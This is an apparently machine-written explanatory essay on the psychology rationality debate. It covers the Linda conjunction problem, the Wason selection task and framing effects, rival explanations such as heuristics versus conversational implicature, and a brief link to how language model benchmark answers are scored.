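# Reasoning errors, interpretation and individual differences: the rationality debate and its bearing on language model benchmarks

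## The classic problems and the explanations for wrong answers

The rationality debate is a dispute in psychology and philosophy over how to interpret wrong answers to reasoning problems. Since the 1960s, psychologists have given people short problems in logic, probability and decision making. On many of these, most people give an answer that is wrong by textbook standards. Some researchers conclude that human reasoning has systematic faults. Others reply that participants understood the question differently than intended, or that the psychologists judged the answers by the wrong standard. The best-known problem concerns a fictional woman named Linda.

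Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement?

The statement that Linda is a feminist bank teller cannot be more probable than the statement that she is a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But the longer statement sounds more like her, and it still does when you know the right answer. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould knew it, yet he wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1988 that "a little homunculus in my head continues to jump up and down", protesting that the description does not fit a mere bank teller.

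### Three problems and their textbook answers

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. In another version, people ranked eight statements about Linda by probability, including these two. The groups ranged from undergraduates with no background in statistics to doctoral students in decision science, and in each group between 85% and 90% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller.

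These answers break the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), which means that the probability that two things are both true is at most the probability that the first is true. The rule holds because P(A and B) equals P(A) times the probability of B given A, which can't exceed 1. If the chance that Linda is a bank teller is 5%, and 90% of the bank tellers who fit her description are active feminists, the chance that she is both is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. No choice of numbers makes the conjunction more probable than one of its parts. Judging it more probable is called the conjunction fallacy.

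Peter Wason's selection task, also from the 1960s, is a test of logic. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, then it has a 3 on the other. The participant must choose exactly the cards that need to be turned over to find out whether the rule is true.

Most people choose the A and the 3, or the A alone, but the textbook answer is the A and the 7. Only an A paired with a number other than 3 can break the rule, so the A card might break it, and so might the 7 card if it has an A on its back. The 3 card can't break the rule whatever is on its back, and the D card is irrelevant. Since the rule has the form "if P then Q", psychologists call the correct choice "P and not-Q". The usual report is that fewer than 10% of people make it, which may be somewhat too low. *The Wason Selection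 Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 104 experiments with abstract rules like this one and found P and not-Q in 19% of cases, though it counted only the four main selections, which raises the percentage. When the rule concerned what people may or must do, such as a minimum age for drinking beer, the figure was 64%.

Neither option in the disease problem is wrong, and the inconsistency appears only when one compares answers to two versions. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease that will probably kill 600 people. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B offers a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the programs described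 differently. Under Program C, 400 people will die. Under Program D, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. In this group, 78% chose D, the gamble.

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so A and C are the same program, and so are B and D. The standard here is expected utility theory, under which a decision maker should value each possible outcome, weight the values by their probabilities, and choose the option with the highest total. A decision maker may prefer either the sure thing or the gamble, but A and C have the same outcome and hence the same utility, so anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. No student saw both versions, so no individual student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have switched from the sure thing to the gamble when the wording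 changed.

In these problems, logic, probability theory and expected utility theory serve as normative models, which determine the correct answer. A descriptive model is an account of how people reason and answer. A prescriptive standard is advice for a particular reasoner on how to proceed with limited time, memory and skill. Such advice is useful in chess, where no player can carry out the perfect analysis that would find the best move. A good coach instead teaches rules of thumb, even though they sometimes miss the best move. Part of the dispute is whether the Linda problem resembles chess in this respect.

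### Five explanations of the same answer

Psychologists describe a gap between the normative answer and the modal response, the answer people give most often. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, discuss five explanations for this gap. The first is that people are systematically irrational. The other four leave people largely rational: performance errors, computational limitations, the experimenter applying the wrong norm, and the participant interpreting the task differently from the experimenter. Any of the five could explain why a participant chooses "bank teller and feminist" in the Linda problem.

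The charge of systematic irrationality is that people regularly reason by a principle that conflicts with the norm. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that this principle is representativeness, the degree to which a case matches a type. They asked a separate group of 88 students to rank the eight statements by how much Linda resembles the typical member of each class, and 85% ranked the feminist bank teller between the active feminist and the plain bank teller. Across the statements, the average ranks for resemblance and for probability correlated at .98. This is what one would expect if people were answering the probability question by resemblance, although a correlation of group averages shows less about any one student's reasoning than its size suggests. Linda does resemble a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, so the alleged irrationality is in using resemblance to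 judge probability, not in the resemblance ranking itself.

A performance error is a temporary lapse of attention or memory by someone who would have answered correctly on another day. Such lapses surely happen, but they cannot explain much of the Linda result. A student who guessed at random between the two statements would pick the longer one half the time. Random inattention therefore moves a group's error rate toward 50%, so something else must explain why 85% chose the longer statement.

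A computational limitation, by contrast, would produce the same failure at every retest. The student may accept the conjunction rule but lack the working memory to hold the description, the two statements and the relation between them in mind at once. If so, the normative answer may not be the right prescriptive standard for that student, just as perfect analysis is not the right standard for a chess player. This explanation seems strained for a problem with two short statements. Tversky and Kahneman also learned from interviews that participants had generally noticed that one statement included the other, but that those without statistical training did not see why this settled the question. A defender of the explanation would have to place the limit at a later step, perhaps in the effort of setting a vivid impression aside.

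Another explanation is that the students understood the question as the experimenters meant it, but the experimenters scored the answers by the wrong norm. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued along these lines. A frequentist holds that a probability is the rate at which something happens over a long series of cases. On that view, "Linda is a bank teller" has no probability in the mathematical sense because it concerns a single case, and the conjunction rule does not govern how confident anyone should be in it. But Tversky and Kahneman point out that the rule also holds in several nonstandard theories of belief, so a critic has to reject more than the ordinary probability calculus.

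The remaining possibility is that the rule was right for the question as written, but the student answered a different question. Next to "bank teller and feminist", the words "bank teller" can suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist. This would be a conversational implicature, which a speaker conveys without stating and hearers infer by assuming that the speaker is cooperative. With the figures used above, the student is then comparing 4.5% for the feminist teller with 0.5% for the non-feminist one, so the longer statement is more probable. Tversky and Kahneman tried to block this reading by lengthening the shorter statement to make clear that it applied "whether or not" Linda was an active feminist, but 57% of 75 students still rated the conjunction higher.

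The wrong-norm and different-construal explanations are easy to confuse because both blame the experimenter rather than the participant. One way to separate them is to ask participants to restate the question in their own words. If the restatement matches what the experimenter intended, any remaining disagreement is about the criterion for a good answer. If it doesn't, the criterion may be correct but irrelevant to the question the participant answered.

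Two people can choose A and D in the disease problem for different reasons. The first reads "200 people will be saved" in A as "at least 200", but sees no hope of extra survivors in C's statement that 400 will die. For this person A and C are different programs, so the choices are not inconsistent under expected utility theory. This is a different construal of the problem, and more explicit wording should change the answers. The second person agrees that A and C are equivalent but thinks it is reasonable to gamble against a loss and play safe with a gain. Rewording won't help here, because this person understands the problem as intended and rejects the requirement that preferences stay the same across descriptions. The dispute is then about whether that requirement is justified.

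In the selection task, it is harder to tell a different construal from a wrong norm. People may treat the four cards as a sample and look for evidence about how likely the rule is to hold in general, as a scientist would when testing a hypothesis. This could count as a different construal, because the experimenter set a deductive problem and the participant took it as an inductive one. It could also count as a wrong norm, if deductive logic is not the proper standard for testing a hypothesis.

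Participants may have erred, or been right, for different reasons. Of the 120 or so students who picked the longer statement about Linda, some may have judged by resemblance, while others may have taken the shorter statement to imply that she was not a feminist. The 85% figure doesn't show how many did each.

The same question arises when researchers score a language model against a benchmark's answer key. An answer that differs from the key may come from faulty reasoning, but it may also be a sound answer to another reading of the question, or the key may rest on the wrong norm.

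### Meliorists, Panglossians and Apologists

Keith Stanovich, himself a party to the dispute, coined the usual names for the three sides in a 1999 book. Meliorists hold that the errors are real and that people can learn to make fewer of them. Panglossians hold that people are in fact rational, and they attribute the apparent errors to slips, to researchers applying the wrong norm, or to participants interpreting the problem differently. Their name comes from Dr. Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best, and few people would choose it for themselves. Apologists concede that people regularly depart from the normative answer, but hold that they do as well as their cognitive limits allow.

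Hitchcock's (2000) review of Stanovich's book *Who Is Rational?*, published under the same title, classes Stanovich as a Meliorist and Gigerenzer as an Apologist. The labels fit arguments better than people, though, since Gigerenzer's claim that the conjunction rule does not apply to judgments about one particular woman is Panglossian.

Hitchcock adds a position that Stanovich left out, Pessimism, which holds that the errors are real and nothing will correct them. A Meliorist therefore has to show that people who commit the conjunction fallacy could learn to avoid it, not just that some people already do. Hitchcock argues that this requires studies of how training affects people's answers.

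## The case that the errors are real

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments started much of the dispute, thought the errors were real, but their claim was narrower than the word "irrational" suggests. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), a reply to Gigerenzer, they restated their view that people judge uncertain matters with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which are often useful but sometimes produce characteristic errors.

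They compared these errors to mistakes of vision. The same mountain looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one, because people use the sharpness of its outline to judge its distance. Judging by sharpness usually works, and when it fails, one can predict the direction of the mistake from the weather. Meliorists call reasoning errors systematic in the same sense, because someone who knows which heuristic people are using can predict which wrong answer they will give.

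### Judging probability by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky thought people answered the Linda problem using the representativeness heuristic, judging probability by fit to a type. Typical cases tend to be common, so fit is often a fair guide to frequency, but not always. In their 1983 paper, they asked 105 students whether it was more representative of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than four times or to vote Democratic, and 65% chose the divorces. Of 102 other students, 83% said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often. Frequent divorce is part of the stereotype because it sets actresses apart from other women, even though few actresses divorce that often.

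On this account, a student who reads Linda's description forms an impression of a politically engaged woman. "Bank teller" fits that impression badly, and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" fits it better because part of it matches. The student makes this comparison automatically while reading the sentences. When asked for a probability, the student relies on the sense of fit, perhaps deliberately as a way of estimating, perhaps without noticing that fit and probability differ. Adding a detail can never make a statement more probable, so the student goes wrong when the detail improves the fit.

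If the description of Linda causes the error, people who don't see the description shouldn't make the error. When Tversky and Kahneman told people only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost all of them ranked "feminist bank teller" as less probable than either "bank teller" or "feminist", so the description drives the answer. But the result doesn't settle how people read "bank teller". Someone who took it to mean a teller who is not a feminist would also rank it above "feminist bank teller" if they knew only Linda's age and sex.

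A tennis problem deals with that worry better. In October 1980, a few months after Björn Borg won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people ranked the probability of several results if he reached the 1981 final. 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more probable than "Borg will lose the first set", which suits a great champion less well. Tversky and Kahneman then showed 56 other people sequences of sets won and lost, and asked which results each sequence was consistent with. Nearly all of them counted a match that Borg lost after dropping the first set as a case of "Borg will lose the first set", and they did not read that statement as implying that he would win or that he wouldn't. This is good evidence about the ordinary meaning of the words, but weaker evidence about what the first group had in mind, because the second group was made up of different people doing a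 different task.

### Stakes, expertise and repetition

People might answer carelessly because nothing depends on the answer. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a die that had four green faces and two red ones. The experimenter rolls it 20 times, and the player wins $25 if a chosen sequence turns up on successive rolls. One option is red-green-red-red-red. Another is the same sequence with a green added in front, green-red-green-red-red-red. The shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does. Starting from any given roll, the shorter has a chance of 2 in 243 and the longer two-thirds of that. But the longer one has a higher proportion of green, so it looks more like the product of a mostly green die. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, compared with 62% of those who only imagined playing.

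The dice problem contains neither the word "probability" nor the word "and", so an unusual reading of those words can't explain the bets. Few of the players seem to have noticed that one sequence contained the other. When 88 other students saw an argument for each choice, 76% picked the correct argument. In the Linda problem, only 35% of 58 students preferred the correct argument to the one based on resemblance.

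Later work on incentives is less favorable to the Meliorists. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, found that with mild incentives, significantly fewer people broke the conjunction rule than Tversky and Kahneman had reported. Across experiments with a total of 3,276 participants, payment multiplied the odds of avoiding the fallacy by about 1.4, although most of the individual experiments found no significant effect. This gain is modest, since if 85% of people err without payment, about 80% would still err with it.

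Payment has a similar effect on the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5. Yechiam and Zeif, in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, pooled comparisons covering 2,836 people and found that payment improved scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation. An earlier meta-analysis had found no effect. Yechiam (2024), in *Behavioral economics enhancers*, reviewed several such meta-analyses and found the benefit of incentives small but robust. Lack of effort therefore explains some of the errors, but most people who make them without payment still make them when paid.

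Talking to other people reduces errors much more. Charness and colleagues found that the rate of violations fell dramatically when participants could consult one another, particularly in groups of three, and they doubt that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions. A Meliorist can accept this finding but argue that if people drop an answer once somebody points out the alternative, they presumably regard it as a mistake themselves. Even so, the mistake does less harm where people decide together.

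Knowing the subject matter doesn't seem to help. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists problems about patients, such as a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung, a condition in which shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five problems, an average of 91% ranked a combination like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. The instructions reminded them that a patient could have several of the symptoms, and 60 of the 62 physicians who answered a follow-up question said they had taken each symptom to be one among several. When the researchers showed 24 other physicians their own errors on the same questionnaire, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

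Knowing statistics helps, at least when the two statements about Linda appear side by side. Asked to rate how likely each statement was, 82% of untrained undergraduates rated the feminist bank teller higher than the bank teller, compared with 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. This is not the training study that Hitchcock asked for, because the graduate students differed from the undergraduates in more than their courses. When the task was to rank eight statements, the doctoral students erred as often as beginners. Training had apparently taught them to apply the rule once they saw that it was relevant, but had not changed their first impression of Linda.

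Gigerenzer's main empirical claim was that errors like these disappear when the question is about frequencies. Fewer people do break the conjunction rule when asked how many women out of a hundred are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky argued that this wording helps because it makes it easy to see that one group contains the other. If so, the wording should make little difference to people who see only one of the two statements. They described Linda to Stanford students and asked them to imagine 1,000 women like her. The 33 students who estimated the number of bank tellers gave a median answer in the range of 13 to 20. The 31 who estimated the number of feminist bank tellers gave a median of more than 50. No individual student contradicted themselves, but Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that comparing separate groups can still reveal an error, just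 as a drug trial can show which of two drugs works better without any patient taking both.

In 2001 Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman ran a joint study because they disagreed about whether frequency questions remove the conjunction effect. A later preregistered replication with 1,032 participants used frequency questions and again found the effect for Linda, but not for a second character called James. A character sketch therefore doesn't guarantee a conjunction effect, and Linda may be an unusually effective one.

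Framing effects can also depend on the number of lives at stake. The psychologist X. T. Wang varied that number in problems like the disease problem. The wording shifted people's choices when 600, 6,000 or 6 billion lives were at stake, as it had in 1981, but not when 6 or 60 were. These results count against treating the framing effect as a fixed feature of human choice, though they don't show that the original result was a fluke.

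### What the errors cost

The errors matter more because they also occur outside laboratories. Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. The invasion gave a plausible reason for the suspension, which made the less probable forecast more convincing.

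Lawyers can exploit the same tendency. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% ranked it as more likely than drug addiction. The second accusation is less likely to be true, because he could have killed an employee for some other reason. An attorney who guesses at a motive may therefore make a case more convincing to a jury while making it less likely to be true.

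The usual medical example is a test for a virus that one person in 1,000 carries. The test detects every carrier but also gives a positive result for 5% of people without the virus. When asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person with a positive result has the virus, people most often say 95%. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, explain that the answer is about 2%, because one carrier and about 50 others will test positive in a group of 1,000 people. People don't always learn from experience to consider how rare a condition is. Kahneman and Tversky cite a 1988 experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which participants diagnosed 250 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. One disease was three times as common as the other, but participants estimated how often each symptom indicated the rarer disease as if the two were equally common.

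Stanovich builds a general argument on cases like these. People habitually bring context to a problem, such as what they already know, what the speaker probably means, and what would make a good story. This helps in conversation, but modern work often requires people to set context aside and reason only from what is stated. A lawyer must distinguish a promise from a statement of intention. Someone operating an aircraft or a nuclear plant can't count on the machine to notice and repair a misunderstanding, as a conversation partner would. Measures of how much abstraction jobs require have risen for decades, and Stanovich and West concluded in 2000 that life is "becoming more like the tests".

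The psychologist Deborah Frisch replied that this is true only of the part of life that people have built. A larger problem is that the argument is about which skills are useful, not which answers are correct. Employers may well need people who can ignore conversational cues, but a student's responding to them in the Linda problem is not in itself a mistake.

The evidence on life outcomes is also weaker than the argument requires. Stanovich and West connect lapses in rational thinking with poor choices of medical treatment, unnecessary surgery, the misuse of evidence in court, unvaccinated children and expensive financial mistakes, but they don't say how closely scores on reasoning problems correlate with any of these. Finding out requires measuring both in the same people, as Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff did in 2007. They found that people who did better on a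 set of decision tasks reported fewer of the bad outcomes that poor decisions can cause, even after allowing for cognitive ability. This gives the Meliorists some support, but the outcomes were self-reported, and the correlation can't show that poor reasoning caused them.

### Are they only hard questions?

In 2000, the personality psychologist David Funder accepted most of the data but denied that they reveal anything irrational. Some people solve these problems without help, and Funder argued that they could not if the human mind had a built-in defect that inevitably led it astray. In his view, the experimenters have collected brain teasers that most people miss, much like the difficult items on a college entrance exam, which nobody takes as proof that human thought is systematically irrational.

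Kahneman answered that he and Tversky had never claimed in the original research that errors were inevitable. Stanovich and West answered that the heuristic is universal even though the error is not, because Linda's description tempts everyone towards the wrong answer but some people, like Gould, override that intuition.

Difficulty alone also doesn't explain why so many people give the same wrong answer. If people who found the Linda problem too hard had simply guessed, the error rate would have been nearer 50% than 85%. Almost everyone gets the order right without the description, even though the logic is no easier. Funder could correctly reply that exam writers also include tempting wrong options, but that doesn't explain why this particular option tempts people, as the representativeness account tries to do.

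Funder's objection does succeed against the stronger claim that people reason badly most of the time. Tversky and Kahneman chose their problems to bring out conjunction errors, and they acknowledged that the results give no unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. The 85% error rate on the Linda problem is therefore weak evidence of how often people make these errors in everyday life.

### A defense for every error

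In 1981 Kahneman complained that defenders of human rationality seemed to recognize only two kinds of error, "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". He wrote that they had a "handy kit of defenses" for anyone accused of an error: "temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment, or judicial mistakes". These correspond to the four innocent explanations of a wrong answer, and Kahneman's point was that one of the four will always be available. Temporary insanity is a performance error, a difficult childhood is a computational limitation, entrapment is a question that invites a different interpretation, and a judicial mistake is the use of the wrong norm.

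The psychologist of reasoning Philip Johnson-Laird wrote in 1983 that one can always find an alternative explanation for an error, so it is unclear what would count as crucial evidence. Lance Rips, who also studied reasoning, similarly warned in 1994 that a determined skeptic can usually explain away any apparent mistake in logic. Stanovich and West added that critics use these explanations selectively. They question the norm or the wording only when most people give the "wrong" answer, although a badly designed problem could also lead most people to the "right" one.

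Gigerenzer similarly objected that the heuristics were so vaguely defined that they could explain almost anything after the fact. Kahneman and Tversky replied that representativeness needs no prior definition because researchers can measure it. In several experiments, one group ranked occupations or fields of study by how well a described person fitted the stereotype of each. A second group ranked them by how probable each was for that person, and a third by how common each was in the population. The rankings by fit and by probability were nearly identical, and the probability rankings did not move toward the population figures even when participants learned that such descriptions were poor predictors. A shift toward those figures would have counted against the account, so it is testable in a way that a purely after-the-fact explanation is not.

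Tversky and Kahneman also proposed a test to distinguish fallacies from misunderstandings. An answer is a fallacy if most people who give it would agree, after a suitable explanation, that they made a real error of reasoning, that they would probably have repeated it in similar problems, and that they should have known better. People who misunderstood the question would instead say that they knew the answer all along. The dismayed physicians fairly clearly committed a fallacy by this test. The undergraduates are harder to classify. One accepted the conjunction rule and then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." That could be an excuse or an accurate report of how the student understood the question. People may also agree with an experimenter out of politeness.

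A better test would have each side state its predictions before seeing the answers. For instance, if wrong answers are momentary lapses, a person who errs on one problem should be no more likely than anyone else to err on the next.

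## The case that people answer a different question

Those who think that participants misunderstood the Linda problem can predict that changing what the question seems to mean should change people's answers, even when the logic stays the same. Psychologists have tested this by rewording the problems and by changing who appears to be asking. Most started from the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained how speakers convey more than their words literally say.

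### How hearers work out what a speaker means

Grice's cooperative principle is that speakers should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. *Gricean Charity* (Lee, 2006) lists the four maxims into which Grice divided it. The maxim of quality is to say only what you believe and have evidence for. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange needs, but no more. A third maxim is to be relevant, and the maxim of manner is to be clear, brief and orderly. Speakers don't always follow these maxims, but hearers generally assume they do.

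Suppose a teacher who has marked every exam tells a colleague, "Some of the students passed." This is literally true even if all of them passed. But the colleague has no reason to doubt that the teacher is being cooperative, and a cooperative teacher who knew that everyone had passed would have said "all". So the teacher must think that some failed. The teacher can also expect the colleague to work this out, and has done nothing to prevent it. The colleague therefore concludes that the teacher meant "some but not all", which is the implicature. It fails if any step towards it fails, for instance if the teacher adds "in fact, all of them" or has marked only half the exams.

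Guy Politzer, a psychologist of reasoning, tested whether people take account of what the speaker knows. In an experiment he describes in *Reasoning, Judgment, and Pragmatics*, participants read that a radar operator had reported that "some spots are large". When the operator had plenty of time and was certain about the screen, about 75% of interpretations were that not all the spots were large. When the operator was hurried and uncertain, the figure dropped to about 50%. Politzer suspects the figure didn't fall further because readers find it hard to keep track of what a fictional character knows.

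An implicature can make a sound inference look like a fallacy. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" suggests that you get nothing if you don't mow it. Someone who draws that conclusion commits a textbook fallacy, but has understood the offer. In a 1983 experiment that Politzer reviews, Barbara Rumain, Jeffrey Connell and Martin Braine told people that if there is a dog in a box, there is an orange in the box. People drew invalid conclusions, such as that a box with no dog has no orange, 70% of the time. The rate fell to 30% when the researchers added that if there is a tiger in the box, there is an orange in the box. The added sentence cancels the suggestion that an orange comes only with a dog. But it also gives people a counterexample, so it may have improved their reasoning as well as changed how they interpreted the first sentence.

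### The experimenter as a speaker

The psychologist Denis Hilton applied this analysis to experiments in general. *The Social Context of Reasoning* (Hilton, 1995) presents a model in which hearers interpret a message partly by what they assume about its source, so the same words can convey different things from different speakers. Participants normally have reason to think that an experimenter is knowledgeable and chose the wording carefully. As Lee points out, they also can't ask what a question means, which encourages them to assume that the natural reading is the intended one. And they know that the experimenter already has the answer, so they have to guess which of their abilities the question is meant to test.

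The philosopher Jonathan Adler argued in 1984 that laboratory problems require people to suspend these habits. The correct answer about Linda follows from the two statements alone, so the description of her is useless. In ordinary conversation, nobody describes a woman's studies and politics and then asks a question unrelated to them. A participant who assumes the experimenter is cooperative will look for a question the description helps to answer.

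Adler's argument best fits the two-statement version of the problem. When people rank eight statements, the description helps with most of the ranking, as Lee notes, yet the error rate is no lower. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, answer that relevance comes in degrees and that the mathematical reading still makes less use of the description than other readings. That may be right, but it makes Adler's argument harder to test.

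Some of the clearest evidence for Hilton's model comes from children. In Jean Piaget's conservation task, an adult shows a child two equal rows of counters, spreads one row out, and asks again whether the rows have the same number. Young children often say the longer row now has more. But an adult who deliberately changes something and then repeats a question seems to be hinting that the answer has changed. In 1975 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson had a "naughty" teddy bear disturb the row instead, as if by accident. Most of the children, aged about four to six, then said the numbers were still equal, but only a small minority did when the adult moved the counters. The children evidently knew more than Piaget's version had revealed, although some may have been watching the bear and repeated their first answer.

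Another of Piaget's tasks resembles the Linda problem more closely. A child sees five daisies and three tulips and is asked, "Are there more daisies or more flowers?" Many children under eight say daisies, apparently because they take "flowers" to mean the tulips. Politzer made the question clearer by first having children point to the flowers and then to the daisies, and by asking whether there were more tulips, more daisies or more flowers. The success rate rose from 6% to 50% among five-year-olds and from 30% to nearly 100% among seven- and eight-year-olds.

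Adults also respond to where information comes from. In a task that Wason devised in 1960, participants try to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule is any three increasing numbers, but most people first propose something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. This is a natural guess if the experimenter picked the example to illustrate the rule. Politzer reports that when Jean-Baptiste Van der Henst and colleagues told participants that a computer had generated the example at random, wrong first proposals fell by half.

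A similar change affects answers to a well-known problem about base rates (how common something is in a population). Kahneman and Tversky told participants that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They presented a description that fitted the stereotype of an engineer and asked how likely it was that the person was one. People gave about the same answer when told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues told some participants that a computer had assembled the description from randomly drawn statements. These participants relied on the description less than those who thought a psychologist had written it.

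Politzer and Laura Macchi went further and replaced the description with a bare statement that it was typical of an engineer. 85% of participants then answered with the base rate alone, compared with 17% of a control group. Politzer argues that the detailed sketch prompts people to use their psychological insight, while the bare statement doesn't. But a typical description is still evidence that someone is an engineer, so a good answer should combine it with the base rate. Conversational cues seem to affect which piece of information people use, but they don't explain why people use only one. Politzer accepts that people have difficulty combining the two.

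Hugo Mercier, who studies reasoning, raised a different doubt in an exchange about Igou's review, *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information*. Telling people that details were chosen at random may give them a reason to ignore information they would otherwise feel obliged to use, without changing how they understand it. If so, part of what looks like a change in interpretation is a change in reasoning.

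### What "bank teller" means

When one statement about Linda mentions feminism and the other doesn't, people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not an active feminist. Suppose there are 100 women like Linda, of whom five are bank tellers, and four of those five are active feminists. Read literally, the shorter statement is true of five women and the longer one of four. If "bank teller" excludes active feminists, the shorter statement is true of only one woman, and people who rank the longer one as more probable are correct.

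Several researchers have tried to block the contrast by rewording the problem. Hertwig and Gigerenzer collected these results, which give the percentage of people who judged the longer statement more probable:

| Change | Standard version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Bank teller "whether or not" she is an active feminist | 89% | 57% |
| Bank teller "regardless of whether or not" she is an active feminist | 77% | 56% |
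| Added option: bank teller who is not a feminist | 80% | 77% |
| A similar added option for another character, Bill | 77% | 49% |
| Bank teller who "may or may not be" an active feminist | 75% | 21% |

The first row is Tversky and Kahneman's own attempt, and the fall is 28 percentage points, measured from the 85% in their plain two-statement version. The drop to 21% is much larger, but Ranald Macdonald and Kenneth Gilhooly, who ran that study, also asked what would most probably be true of Linda in ten years, so the new wording may not explain the whole drop. The added option made almost no difference in the Linda problem, though it should have been a strong test, because "bank teller" can hardly mean "bank teller who is not a feminist" when both are on the list.

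In 1989, Franca Agnoli and David Krantz tested whether people silently add "and not a feminist" to "bank teller". If they do, writing those words out should leave the error rate unchanged, and ruling out that reading should lower it. Neither prediction held. Hertwig and Gigerenzer nevertheless estimate from the whole set of studies that between 20% and 50% of participants read "bank teller" as excluding feminists.

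Another approach is to ask people how they understood the statement. Dulany and Hilton (1991) did this in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*. In the first of their four experiments, 61 people answered the Linda problem and then chose among four interpretations of "Linda is a bank teller". The options were that she is not an active feminist, that she probably is, that she probably isn't, and that she is a bank teller whether or not she is a feminist. Of the 32 people who ranked the conjunction higher, only 16 chose the last, literal interpretation. Dulany and Hilton counted these 16 people, 26% of participants, as having committed the fallacy. Across all their experiments, they put the rate between 0% and 38%.

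Those figures understate how often people err when they read the statement literally. Of the 61 participants, 16 read it literally and still erred. At most, all 29 who didn't err also read it literally, so at least 36% of the literal readers (16 of 45) got it wrong. The participants also reported their interpretation after answering, and some may have picked whichever one made their answer look sensible.

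The same researchers found evidence on both sides. Lee reports that only 28% of their participants understood "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" as Tversky and Kahneman had intended, so some of the 57% who still preferred the conjunction may have misread the new wording too. But when asked to explain in their own words what "Linda is a bank teller" had meant to them, many participants treated it as irrelevant. Both statements made her a bank teller, so for them it was "a constant that cancelled", leaving only the question of whether she was a feminist.

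This is a mistake in reasoning, as Lee recognizes. Dividing both sides of the comparison by the five bank tellers turns 5 against 4 into 1 against 0.8. The shorter statement becomes a certainty rather than a blank. The chance that a bank teller like Linda is a feminist can't exceed that, so participants who cancelled properly would have reached the textbook answer.

Politzer and Ira Noveck avoided the problem of self-reports by changing the grammar. Their participants read about Daniel, a brilliant and determined student, and judged whether he had entered medical school, had dropped out of it for lack of interest, or had graduated from it. Nobody can drop out or graduate without entering, so entering must be the most probable, but none of the sentences contains "and". In this version 31% made a conjunction error. A second group read that Daniel "entered Medical School and graduated", or that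 he entered and dropped out, next to the plain statement that he entered. Their error rate was 53%, compared with 77% on a problem like Linda's. Adding "and" raised the error rate by 22 points although the possible outcomes were the same, which is good evidence for the contrast reading, but the 31% error rate without "and" needs another explanation.

### What "probable" means

Someone who takes "bank teller" literally may still not read "probable" in its mathematical sense. In everyday English the word can also mean plausible, credible or supported by the evidence. Linda's description gives no reason to think she is a bank teller, but good reason to think she is a feminist. If the question is which statement the description better supports, "feminist bank teller" is a reasonable answer, even though feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber bank tellers.

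Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom ranked the conjunction above "bank teller". The students then had to explain the task to an imaginary person who didn't know the German word for probability. They produced 39 paraphrases, only seven of them mathematical, such as "frequency" or "percentage". Twelve of the 15 who broke the conjunction rule gave no mathematical paraphrase.

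However, a nonmathematical reading doesn't always justify the answer. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", with nine mentions. If it is possible that Linda is a feminist bank teller, it is also possible that she is a bank teller, so this reading gives no reason to prefer the longer statement. Readings such as "plausibility" can give a reason, because a detailed story can be more plausible in the everyday sense than a bare one.

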